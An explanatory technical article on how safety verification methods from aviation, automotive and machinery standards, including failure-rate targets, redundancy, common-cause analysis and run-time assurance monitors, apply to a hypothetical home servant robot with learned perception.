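# Verification methods from aircraft, automotive and machine-tool safety applied to autonomous robots

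## How industry shows that a machine is safe, and what changes when the machine decides for itself

Safety verification means showing, before a machine goes into service, that the risk of injury from it is acceptably low. Makers of aircraft, cars and machine tools have done this for decades, with many of the same methods. They duplicate critical hardware, add separate systems that can override the main controller, prove properties of control algorithms mathematically, and use tests to support their calculations of how likely a dangerous failure is. Most of these methods were developed for machines that follow a fixed program or a human operator.

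*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) defines an autonomous robot as a machine that uses artificial intelligence, has a physical presence in the real world and interacts with it. The paper calls a system autonomous if it makes decisions in response to its input without human involvement. How much the established verification methods can show about the safety of such a machine depends on what each method was designed to do.

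### A servant robot

As an example, a robot with a wheeled base and one arm brings drinks to an elderly person at home. Its top speed is 1 m/s, a slow walking pace. Its brakes act 0.1 s after a sensor registers an obstacle and slow the robot at 2 m/s². Cameras feed a neural network trained to recognise people, furniture and cups, and trained planning software chooses the route and the arm's movements. The network and the planning software are learned components, which means their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

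The robot also has a separate protective stop, made up of a laser distance sensor low on the base, a small logic unit and the brakes. It takes no input from the learned software. When something comes too near, the stop cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes, whatever the planner has commanded.

From speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, the robot needs a distance of v·t + v²/(2a) to stop. At top speed this is 0.10 m + 0.25 m = 0.35 m, and the stop takes 0.6 s. If the sensor first detects a leg at 0.30 m, the robot hits it at about 0.45 m/s, even though every part has worked.

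### Hazard, risk and safety function

The basic vocabulary comes from international standards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the version in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Harm is physical injury or damage to persons. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which ISO 26262 narrows to harm from malfunctioning behaviour. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is the absence of risk that is unreasonable by a society's moral standards. By this definition, the servant robot can count as safe even if it might hurt someone, as long as the risk is not unreasonable. Its moving base is a hazard, its owner's broken hip would be a harm, and the risk depends on how often the base runs into her and how hard.

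European machinery law sets the order in which designers must deal with hazards, as described in *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a handbook from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV). Designers first remove or reduce a hazard through the design itself, for instance by making the robot light and slow. They then add protective measures for any hazard that remains, and turn to warnings, instruction and training last.

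A protective measure that works through the control system is a safety function, meaning a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. One example is the protective stop, which brings the robot into a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. Here the safe state is standstill. *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, lists what the designer should write down for each safety function, including the triggering event, the response, the time allowed for reaching the safe state, the behaviour when power fails and the required grade of reliability. For the servant robot, the designer might write that when an object comes within the protective distance, the robot must cut motor power, brake and reach standstill within 0.6 s, and that springs must close the brakes if power fails.

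According to DGUV, a machine's required grade depends on whether an injury would heal, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long, and whether they could still get out of the way. An elderly person may die of a fall, shares her rooms with the robot all day and may not step aside in time, so all three factors raise the grade. ZVEI, working from a 2021 draft of the machine standard ISO 13849, breaks the question of escape down further. An unskilled user and a part that moves faster than 250 mm/s, a quarter of the robot's top speed, both count toward a higher grade.

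Engineers then verify and validate the machine. Verification checks that they built it to its specification, and validation checks that the specification was the right one. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, developers validate that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. Machine builders use the terms a little differently. In the ISO 13849 procedure that DGUV describes, verification compares the grade achieved with the grade required, and validation confirms that the control system meets all its functional and performance requirements. A protective stop that reliably detects legs can pass both ISO 13849 checks even if nobody wrote a requirement about a person who has fallen and lies with one arm stretched out below the laser beam.

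### Random hardware failure, systematic failure and functional insufficiency

Suppose the servant robot fails to stop for its owner. The cause can lie in three quite different places.

The laser diode in the distance sensor may have lost power with age. This is a random hardware failure, in which wear or chance breaks a physical part. ISO 26262, as quoted in *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014), describes such a failure as unpredictable in time but subject to a probability distribution. Nobody can predict when a particular sensor will fail, but records from many sensors give a failure rate. *SISSA* (2024), a paper on monitoring vehicle electronics, uses the bathtub curve to describe how this rate changes over a part's life, with early failures in new parts, a long steady period, and wear-out at the end. A single hourly rate describes the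 steady period, so it holds only if somebody replaces the part before it wears out.

A programmer may have entered the protective distance in the wrong unit. This is a systematic failure, a mistake in specification, design or software that recurs whenever the same conditions occur. Every robot with the same software has it, and so does a spare computer running the same program. DGUV counts dimensioning, logical and software faults in this group, with software making up a large proportion. ZVEI warns that errors in the specification carry through to all later work. Because ageing doesn't cause these mistakes, probability theory is of little use for assessing them. Engineers instead rely on written requirements, reviews, coding rules and tests, and do more of this work when the required grade is higher.

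A hazard can also arise when every part works as designed, which is called a functional insufficiency. For example, the owner's black woollen skirt may absorb so much of the laser light that too little returns for the sensor to register a leg. ISO 26262 excludes such cases by definition. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the standard covers departures from the intended behaviour, not whether the intended behaviour is itself safe.

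ISO 21448, published in its current form in 2022, fills that gap for cars. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Koopman and Widen summarise its two kinds of functional insufficiency: an insufficiency of specification, where the requirements are incomplete, and a performance insufficiency, where the technology reaches its limits. Either can lie dormant until a triggering condition activates it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a triggering condition as a combination of circumstances that makes a component's output dangerously wrong. The black skirt is a triggering condition. Developers who follow ISO 21448 look for hazardous scenarios, improve the design, and repeat this until they judge that undiscovered scenarios leave no unreasonable risk.

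Many functional insufficiencies come from learned components. Koopman and Widen give the example of a training set with too few people in yellow clothing. A network trained on it might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. The servant robot's training set might lack pictures of people asleep under blankets.

Most real faults can be sorted into these groups. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) do this for cameras, laser scanners and radar in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. They place hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262, and treat rain, fog and other outside interference as performance limitations and triggering conditions under ISO 21448. They also needed a category for combinations. For example, a laser scanner might miss a person's leg because its diode has lost a little power and the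 person's skirt absorbs a little light, even though either might be harmless alone.

Researchers disagree about whether functional insufficiencies need their own framework. ISO 21448 is based on the view that they need different measures from faults. The skirt example supports this, since a second identical sensor protects against a dead diode but also fails to detect black wool. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that developers must keep two sets of documents consistent. It also finds no way to validate a safety concept with the measures in ISO 26262 when the sensors are noisy, as all real sensors are. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for finding insufficiencies of specification. This seems the more serious problem, because a test engineer can measure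 how much light a hundred fabrics return but has no list of the requirements that everyone forgot.

### The family of standards and their target rates

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and several industries have adapted it. Machine builders can use either of two standards. IEC 62061 adapts IEC 61508 for machinery, while ISO 13849 is based on an older European standard and covers hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical controls as well as electrical ones. DGUV reports that 90% of the 715 respondents to a survey in 2012 and 2013 used ISO 13849. An attempt to merge the two ended in October 2015 without a joint standard. Carmakers use ISO 26262. Aviation has its own standards. A federal regulation sets the objective for large aeroplanes, and the FAA accepts ARP4754, for developing aircraft and systems, and DO-178C, for software, as part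 of showing that a design meets it.

All these families attach numbers to their grades. ISO 13849 gives a safety function a performance level (PL) from a to e according to its average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, and IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. A failure that only stops the robot unnecessarily does not normally count as dangerous. The hourly figures apply to functions that have to act more than about once a year, such as the servant robot's protective stop. For functions needed less often, IEC 61508 uses the probability that the function fails when needed.

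ZVEI lists the figures for PL a to e and SIL 1 to 3. Each SIL spans a factor of ten, so SIL 4 covers the next factor of ten below SIL 3. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) likewise puts the strictest level of IEC 61508 at 10⁻⁹ per hour. For ASIL D, the strictest automotive grade, *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) gives a limit of 10⁻⁸ residual hardware failures per hour. The 2022 paper's cross-industry comparison, which it describes as approximate, places ASIL D between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The table uses the stricter 2019 figure.

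| Grade | Standard or guidance | Target rate per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL a | ISO 13849 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| PL b | ISO 13849 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| PL c | ISO 13849 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 hours |
| PL d | ISO 13849 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| PL e | ISO 13849 | below 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| SIL 1 | IEC 61508 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
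| SIL 2 | IEC 61508 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | IEC 61508 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | IEC 61508 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |
| ASIL D | ISO 26262 | at most 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |
| Catastrophic failure condition, large aeroplanes | FAA guidance | on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less, per flight hour | 1 billion hours |

PL d and SIL 2 thus cover the same range, PL e corresponds to SIL 3, and SIL 4 is not used for machinery. The upper limit of PL d is one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A million hours is about 114 years, but the rate describes failures across a fleet, not the lifespan of one brake circuit. If a thousand servant robots each run ten hours a day, they total 3.65 million hours a year, and at the upper limit of PL d three or four of them will lose their protective stop in that time. Such a failure injures someone only if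 a person is in the robot's way before anyone notices the fault.

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the aviation figure from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and gives each one a hundredth of the total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that one or more failures bring about, and the FAA calls it catastrophic when it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The rows of the table therefore measure different things. The aviation row limits one failure condition of a whole aeroplane, a PL or SIL row limits one safety function, and the ASIL D row limits leftover hardware failures, so the table does not show that an aeroplane is a hundred times safer than a PL e machine.

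### What a target rate covers

The calculation behind a PL uses the expected lifetimes of the components, their arrangement (which ISO 13849 sorts into architecture categories), the share of failures that self-tests detect, and the precautions against common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several redundant channels. It covers only random hardware failures, so it leaves out a programmer's use of the wrong unit and a sensor's failure to detect a black skirt. A manufacturer could therefore state truthfully that the protective stop has a dangerous failure rate below one per million hours, even if the robot ran into someone wearing black wool every week.

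The standards make up for part of this with requirements beyond the number. ISO 13849 requires measures against systematic failures before a designer can claim a PL, and how strong they must be depends on the PL. Aviation goes further. The FAA wants numerical analysis to supplement engineering judgment, not replace it, and regards a calculation alone as generally too weak to show that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable. Designers must also assume that any single component can fail during any flight, however unlikely, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. A separate process called development assurance addresses mistakes in requirements, design and software, and its rigour depends on how bad the consequences would be. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to put probabilities on mistakes by pilots and mechanics.

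None of these additions directly addresses a sensor that meets its specification but still cannot detect a black skirt. This omission matters little for most machine tools, because the designer knows what will pass in front of the sensor.

### What the older methods take for granted

Established methods assume, among other things, a complete specification. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent, including the measures against risk. Engineers can write that intent down for a paper-cutting guillotine, one of DGUV's worked examples, because the blade has few movements and each has its conditions. "Bring the tea without hurting anyone" is not a specification of this kind for a servant robot. Its engineers can specify the speed limit and the force of the arm, but nobody has written the rule by which its trained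 network tells a person from a coat on a chair.

These methods also assume a bounded environment. An aeroplane's equipment has to work throughout the operating envelope in the flight manual. Certification standards and precedent limit the severity of the weather it must handle, and the pilot keeps the aeroplane out of anything worse. Koopman and Widen point out that an autonomous vehicle has to enforce such limits without a pilot. They argue that stopping safely at the limit is hard, and that recognising that the vehicle has crossed it is harder. The hazards outside the limit may also have a heavy-tailed distribution, with a great many kinds of hazard that are each very rare. Engineers can then remove every hazard they have met in testing and still leave a substantial part of the risk. A private home looks like this kind of environment, with its visiting toddlers, Christmas trees, spilled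 milk and mirrors.

Safety evidence for conventional machines also assumes that their behaviour is fixed. The evidence for an aeroplane applies to aircraft built to the approved design and operated and maintained by approved procedures. For simple systems, the FAA still accepts direct tests that characterise the performance completely, but it concedes that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible. The servant robot is a very complex system. Even if the manufacturer freezes the trained software, the robot's actions are not all set in advance, because the planner composes a new action for each scene and a slightly different camera image can lead to a different route. If the manufacturer retrains the network after delivery, test results from the old version may not hold for the new one. Luckcuck and colleagues conclude that testing and simulation alone cannot provide enough evidence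 for certifying such robots. They work on mathematical verification and argue for its use, but regulators' own doubts about exhaustive testing also support their conclusion.

Finally, the methods rely on a competent human. An aircraft safety analysis may rely on the crew to correct a failure, provided that they will recognise the warning and have time to act. The automotive grades take into account controllability, the chance that someone involved can still avert the harm. Koopman and Widen call this potentially problematic for a vehicle with no one at the wheel. In one of their cases, a robotaxi braked hard, struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and stopped. Its software then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. A human driver who had felt the impact would have had reason to get out and look. The servant robot's owner has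 no training in operating it and may be the person lying on the floor.

The servant robot as a whole breaks all four assumptions, but some of its parts do not. The laser diode ages at the same rate whatever software plans the route, so its failure rate is as meaningful here as in a machine tool. The protective stop has a specification a few lines long, gives one fixed response and needs no skill from the owner. It depends on distance and on how surfaces reflect the laser, so its environment has far fewer unknowns than that of the cameras, although black wool is one of them. This simplicity also limits what the stop can do. It can keep the base from driving into a leg that its sensor registers, but it cannot detect that the arm is about to tip hot tea into the owner's lap.

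## Redundant hardware and its limits

The servant robot's protective stop has only one of each part. If the laser diode fails, nothing else keeps the base from driving into its owner's leg. The usual remedy is redundancy, fitting a second or third part that can do the same job. This helps less when the parts fail together than when they fail separately.

### Comparison, voting and dissimilar channels

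A channel is a complete chain from sensor to output. In duplication with comparison, two channels do the same job and a comparator checks that they agree. A disagreement doesn't show which channel is wrong, so the comparator puts the machine in its safe state. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early uses. In the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects itself if their outputs differ by more than a set threshold for a set time. The crew can still fly and land using backup procedures. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red.

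A machine with three channels can outvote a faulty channel and keep operating, which matters most where stopping is dangerous. If each channel fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, a two-out-of-three vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.001 this is about three in a million, more than 300 times lower than for one channel. If p is above one half, voting makes failure more likely than with one channel. When the outputs are numbers, the voter can take the middle one. For example, rudder commands of 4.9°, 5.0° and 30° produce 5.0°. The voter has to be very reliable, because its failure makes all three channels useless.

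The Boeing 777 combines voting with dissimilar hardware. Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, describes three primary flight computers with dissimilar processors, each sending its data through an independent channel. A design flaw in one make of processor therefore should not affect the others. In a newsgroup post, Palin states that the flight control program is written in Ada and compiled with a different compiler for each processor. If so, the arrangement protects against a flawed chip or compiler, but a mistake in the Ada program would affect every channel. The Airbus A320 has five dissimilar computers that run four different software packages. On the Space Shuttle, four computers ran identical software and a fifth ran a different program, in case a software error disabled all four.

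Cars use a cheaper form of duplication inside a single chip. Two processor cores run in lockstep, executing the same instructions, often a few clock cycles apart, while a circuit compares their results. If a stray particle flips a bit in one core, the results differ and the chip resets or signals a fault. The delay makes a voltage spike less likely to corrupt both cores in the same way. However, both cores run the same program, so a programming mistake produces the same wrong result in each, and the comparison doesn't detect it.

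ISO 26262 also lets carmakers divide a demanding requirement between redundant elements, a method called ASIL decomposition. If two elements can each meet an ASIL D requirement alone, and are sufficiently independent, developers may build each of them under the less demanding rules for ASIL B. Decomposition eases the rules for design and testing, but does not change the limit on random hardware failures for the whole function. Developers must show that no shared power supply, memory or software library can disable both elements.

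### How ISO 13849 grades an architecture

ISO 13849 defines five categories of architecture for safety functions. The first three have a single channel, and the last two have two channels.

| Category | Arrangement | Mean time to dangerous failure, per channel | Diagnostic coverage | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel of suitable parts | Low to medium | None | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried parts | High | None | c |
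| 2 | One channel, with equipment that tests it | Low to high | 60% to below 99% | d |
| 3 | Two channels that monitor each other, so that no single fault removes the protection | Low to high | 60% to below 99% | e |
| 4 | As Category 3, and an accumulation of undetected faults does not remove the protection either | High | At least 99% | e |

The mean time to dangerous failure (MTTF_D) is the average time until a channel fails in a way that could remove the protection. At a constant dangerous failure rate λ, it equals 1/λ. In the standard, 3 to 10 years is low, 10 to 30 years is medium and 30 to 100 years is high. The designer calculates a channel's MTTF_D by adding the dangerous failure rates of its parts and taking the reciprocal of the sum.

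Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. The designer averages it over all the parts, giving the most weight to those that fail most often. Coverage from 60% to below 90% is low, from 90% to below 99% is medium, and 99% or more is high.

For Categories 2 to 4, the design must also score at least 65 out of 100 on a checklist of precautions against common-cause failures. The 2015 edition awards 15 points for keeping the channels physically apart, 20 for using different technologies, and 25 for protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference. Scoring above 65 does not improve the PL.

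The designer uses these inputs to look up the PL. In the standard's simplified table, a Category 3 design with medium diagnostic coverage reaches PL c if its MTTF_D is low, and PL d if its MTTF_D is medium or high. A more detailed table allows PL e when MTTF_D is near the top of the high band.

### The protective stop with one channel and with two

Suppose the servant robot's laser sensor has a dangerous failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, its logic unit 2 × 10⁻⁷, and its brakes and motor switch together 3 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or an MTTF_D of 114 years. ISO 13849 caps a channel's MTTF_D at 100 years except in Category 4, so this channel is treated as having 100 years, which is rated high.

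Even so, a stop with a single untested channel would reach PL b at most, however low its calculated failure rate. Under the standard, complex electronics do not count as well-tried components, and a laser sensor with a processor inside is complex, so the stop falls into Category B.

Automatic tests could move a single-channel system to Category 2. On every sweep, the sensor could measure a reference target inside its own housing, and separate test equipment could stop the robot if the reading were wrong. However, a part that fails just after a test would still leave the robot unprotected until the next one.

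For Category 3, the designer adds a second sensor, logic unit, motor switch and brake. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous failures in the sensors and logic units but only 60% in the brakes and switches, the weighted average is 0.5 × 90% + 0.2 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%, which counts as low. The stop then reaches PL d. The robot could also test its brakes each morning by pushing against them with the motors and checking that the wheels stay still. If this raised their coverage to 90%, the average would reach 90%, and the stop could reach PL e.

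### Common-cause failures

A short formula shows what limits the benefit of the second channel. Let λ be the dangerous failure rate of each channel, T the time between complete tests, and β the share of failures that disable both channels at once. The rate at which the robot loses its protective stop (PFH) is then approximately

PFH ≈ (1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

The first term covers independent failures, which occur in each channel at the rate (1 − β)λ. Averaged over the interval T between complete tests, the probability that a given channel has already failed is about (1 − β)λT/2. Multiplying this by the other channel's failure rate, and doubling the result because either channel may fail first, gives (1 − β)²λ²T. The second term covers common causes, where a single event disables both channels. The formula does not include the benefit of automatic tests run between the complete ones.

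For λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours) and β = 5%, the first term is 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ and the second is 5 × 10⁻⁸. The total is about 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and common causes account for 86% of it.

| β | PFH per hour | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 114 times |
| 2% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 35 times |
| 5% | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 17 times |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 times |
| 100% | 10⁻⁶ | none |

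At β = 5%, two channels can be at most 20 times better than one, however often they are tested. Testing every day instead of every year lowers the result only from 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁸. In the thousand-robot fleet described earlier, a second channel with β = 5% would reduce dangerous failures of the stop from three or four a year to about one every five years.

The size of β depends on mundane details. Spilled tea can seep into both sensor housings, and carpet fluff can cover both windows. Both logic units may draw power from the same battery, and both brakes may come from the same faulty batch. Designers can separate and seal the housings and buy the brakes from two suppliers. But they rarely have enough failure records to measure β for a new product, so they estimate it, and in this example the estimate determines most of the answer.

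### Ariane 5 flight 501

Identical channels give no protection against a design mistake. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement. The two systems had identical hardware and software, and one ran alongside the active one, ready to take over at once.

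The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One line converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a floating-point number to an integer. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the value grew too large for the conversion. The engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that these three had physical limits or a large safety margin. They had not checked this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory.

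The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. According to extracts from the inquiry report published by Universität Bielefeld, the backup shut down first, 36.7 seconds into the sequence, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The failed calculation was part of a procedure for aligning the unit before launch. The procedure was still running only because earlier Ariane models had needed it in case of a late hold in the countdown.

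Shutting down a unit makes sense after a random hardware failure, when a healthy backup can take over. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed a culture of addressing only random hardware failures, and pointed out that the shutdown rule had switched off two healthy units. The units could have kept sending their best estimates instead. Ground tests with simulated signals from the planned flight would have exposed the error, but the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

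The two-channel formula would have given this pair of units an excellent score. But the formula requires a failure rate, which the conversion error did not have because it was certain to occur on Ariane 5's trajectory and had not occurred on Ariane 4's.

### Separately written software

Identical programs fail identically, so N-version programming uses different ones. Several teams write programs from the same specification without contact, and a voter compares the outputs. The system would be very reliable if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson doubted that they would, because people working on a hard problem tend to make the same mistakes even when they work alone.

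They tested the assumption with 27 programs, nine written by students at the University of Virginia and eighteen by students at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a separate, heavily tested reference program.

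Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right answer on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs with multiple failures. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

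About half of the faults they found appeared in two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact mathematics but can give wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, accounted for an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. Programs from the two universities also shared faults with each other.

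*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a theoretical explanation for why different programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent overall. Some inputs are harder than others, so even programs that fail independently on any given input tend to fail on the same hard ones. If θ is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, the probability that two programs both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and each causes a tenth of all programs to fail, while the rest cause no failures. A single program then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent overall, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on one in ten thousand.

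Defenders of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, objected that the students had followed a "casual programming process". They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to a UCLA experiment with six programs in which only one of 82 faults found before acceptance had an identical match in another program. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independent failure. Counting identical faults does not test this, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left little room for the programs to differ.

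Further experiments supported their finding that failures are not independent. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt, Caglayan, Knight and colleagues (1991) studied 20 programs written for NASA and also found that failures were dependent. John Kelly, one of the critics, co-wrote the paper. But the critics did have a point about process. Bishop reports that a later flight control experiment with stricter rules and far more acceptance testing produced fewer shared faults. He also explains why the missile problem may be close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with a logical OR, so an error in one condition shows in the output only when all the others are false. Since every program receives the same inputs, hidden errors in different programs tend to show up together.

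Voting can still improve reliability when failures are dependent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, summarise a 1997 argument by Les Hatton that three ordinary programs with a majority vote would still be more reliable than one program that took the whole development budget. In the data from the 27 programs, an average two-out-of-three vote fails about 19 times less often than an average single program. The improvement would be several hundred times if failures were independent, but few other techniques offer as much as 19.

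Littlewood and colleagues nevertheless rejected this as a general rule. In the NASA data, the benefit ranged from 2 to 64 times, depending on which sensor failures the test simulated. Hatton had also assumed that the benefit grows as the individual programs improve. The missile data broadly fit this assumption, but in the NASA data the benefit tended to be smallest where the programs were already most reliable. Individual sets of programs also differ widely from the average. Bishop notes that most sets of three NASA programs masked every failure in a given operating mode, while one set in ten reduced failures by 20% or less. A manufacturer buys one set and cannot easily tell which kind it has. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that, at the failure rates required for airliners, no experiment can justify assuming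 that programs fail independently.

Cost used to be the other obstacle, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports renewed interest now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. But these versions may not be independent, because programs written by the same model could easily contain the same mistakes, much as the students shared misconceptions about cosines.

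### Duplicating a learned perception system

The same problem is harder to solve for the servant robot's cameras and neural network. The simplest kind of duplication, running a copy of the network on a second computer, protects against a broken chip or a loose cable. But two copies that receive the same image give the same answer, so if one fails to recognise a person asleep under a blanket, the other fails too. A second camera provides a slightly different image, which may help in a borderline case, but it does not improve the network's ability to recognise a sleeping person.

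Engineers could instead train two networks separately, with different designs and different training images, but both can still fail on the same inputs. A person in a dark corridor or half hidden behind a sofa is hard to detect for any network that relies on camera images, and the two training sets may lack the same unusual scenes. Multiplying the two error rates is therefore an unsafe way to estimate how often both networks fail together.

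Bishop measures the overlap with a dependency factor, which is the actual rate of joint failures divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. Suppose that each of two networks misses a person in one image out of 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the person in one image out of a million. If a fifth of each network's misses coincide with the other's, both miss the person in one image out of 5,000, and the dependency factor is 200. The second network still removes four fifths of the misses, but a safety calculation that assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint misses by a factor of 200.

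To obtain such a figure, the manufacturer would have to run both networks on labelled images from real homes and count the cases that both miss. It should count them separately for each kind of scene, because a good average could hide that both networks almost always miss people on the floor. A carmaker that wanted to build an ASIL D person detector from two ASIL B networks would need similar evidence of independence.

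Comparing the outputs also raises problems that hardware engineers seldom face. The safest rule is to stop whenever either network detects a person, but this adds up their false alarms. If each network processes 25 images a second and raises one false alarm in 10,000 images, a robot with one network stops needlessly about every seven minutes, and a robot with two does so about twice as often. The designer can reduce false alarms by requiring a detection in several consecutive images, but waiting for five more images takes 0.2 s, in which the robot travels another 20 cm at top speed.

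Trained planners are even harder to compare. One may steer left around a chair while the other steers right, and both routes may be safe, so disagreement does not necessarily indicate a fault. Averaging the two routes would steer the robot into the chair. A comparator can check whether two processors have calculated the same number, but before it can compare two planners, engineers must define which differences indicate a fault.

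Combining sensors that work on different physical principles is more promising. A camera may pick out the black skirt that the laser misses if the carpet is pale. The laser still works in the dark, when the camera does not, and a pressure-sensitive bumper registers contact whatever the colour or the light. In the theory that Bishop describes, if different inputs are hard for different channels, joint failures can be even rarer than they would be if the channels failed independently. This is also a reason to pair a complex controller with a simpler monitor that can override it. Different sensors can still share a weakness, for example when they are all mounted too high to detect an arm on the floor.

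*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-based prototype that slows or stops an industrial robot when a person comes near. It has two identical computing nodes, each with an inexpensive Rockchip RK3588 processor, its own memory and its own power supply. Each node analyses the camera images and produces a safety signal independently. The nodes also exchange a regular "heartbeat" message and measure each other's supply voltages. A language model helped turn the text of ISO 13849 into a distance rule during design, but it is not used while the robot is running.

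Over 10,000 processing cycles in three scenes, the system took 35 to 40 ms on average from image to decision, and 58 ms at most. At its top speed, the servant robot travels less than 6 cm in 58 ms. This is only the longest time observed, and other cycles could take longer. The team then caused faults on purpose. The system detected a stalled neural processor in 2 ms, a drop in supply voltage in 38 ms and a lost heartbeat in 52 ms. It took 2 s to detect a sensor fault, because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. After a voltage drop or a lost heartbeat, the node needed about 40 s to restart, during which the robot depended on the other node alone.

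Huang and colleagues describe their design as a path towards Category 3 and PL d, but do not claim certification. The two monitored channels match the structure of Category 3. A PL also requires an MTTF_D for each channel, a percentage for diagnostic coverage and a score for common-cause precautions, and the paper reports none of these. The monitoring worked for the four kinds of fault injected, but these tests do not show what share of all dangerous failures it would catch.

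The tests also concentrate on faults that disable one node. The paper does not report how often the detector misses a person, or how often both nodes miss the same person. When one of two identical nodes misses someone, the other could miss them too nearly every time. In separate trials on a workstation, the team tried to recognise unusual objects and dangerous human behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.87 across six sets of test data. A second node running the same software would protect these functions against a power failure, but it would not improve the scores.

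## Independent safety channels

An independent safety channel is a separate system, much simpler than the main controller, that monitors the robot's behaviour and overrides the main controller near a limit. Only the safety channel needs full verification, so engineers can leave the main controller unproven. The servant robot's protective stop is one example. Voting, by contrast, needs several channels that can each do the whole job. In the servant robot, these would be several trained planners, whose routes are hard to compare.

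Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call the general method run-time assurance. A main controller, which may be a human pilot, a conventional program or a neural network, proposes a command. A monitor compares the machine's state with a limit and either lets the command through or replaces it with one from a backup controller. The first priority is to keep the machine within its safety limits, and the second is to change the commands as little as possible. If the monitor and the backup work correctly, the machine stays within its limits whatever the main controller proposes.

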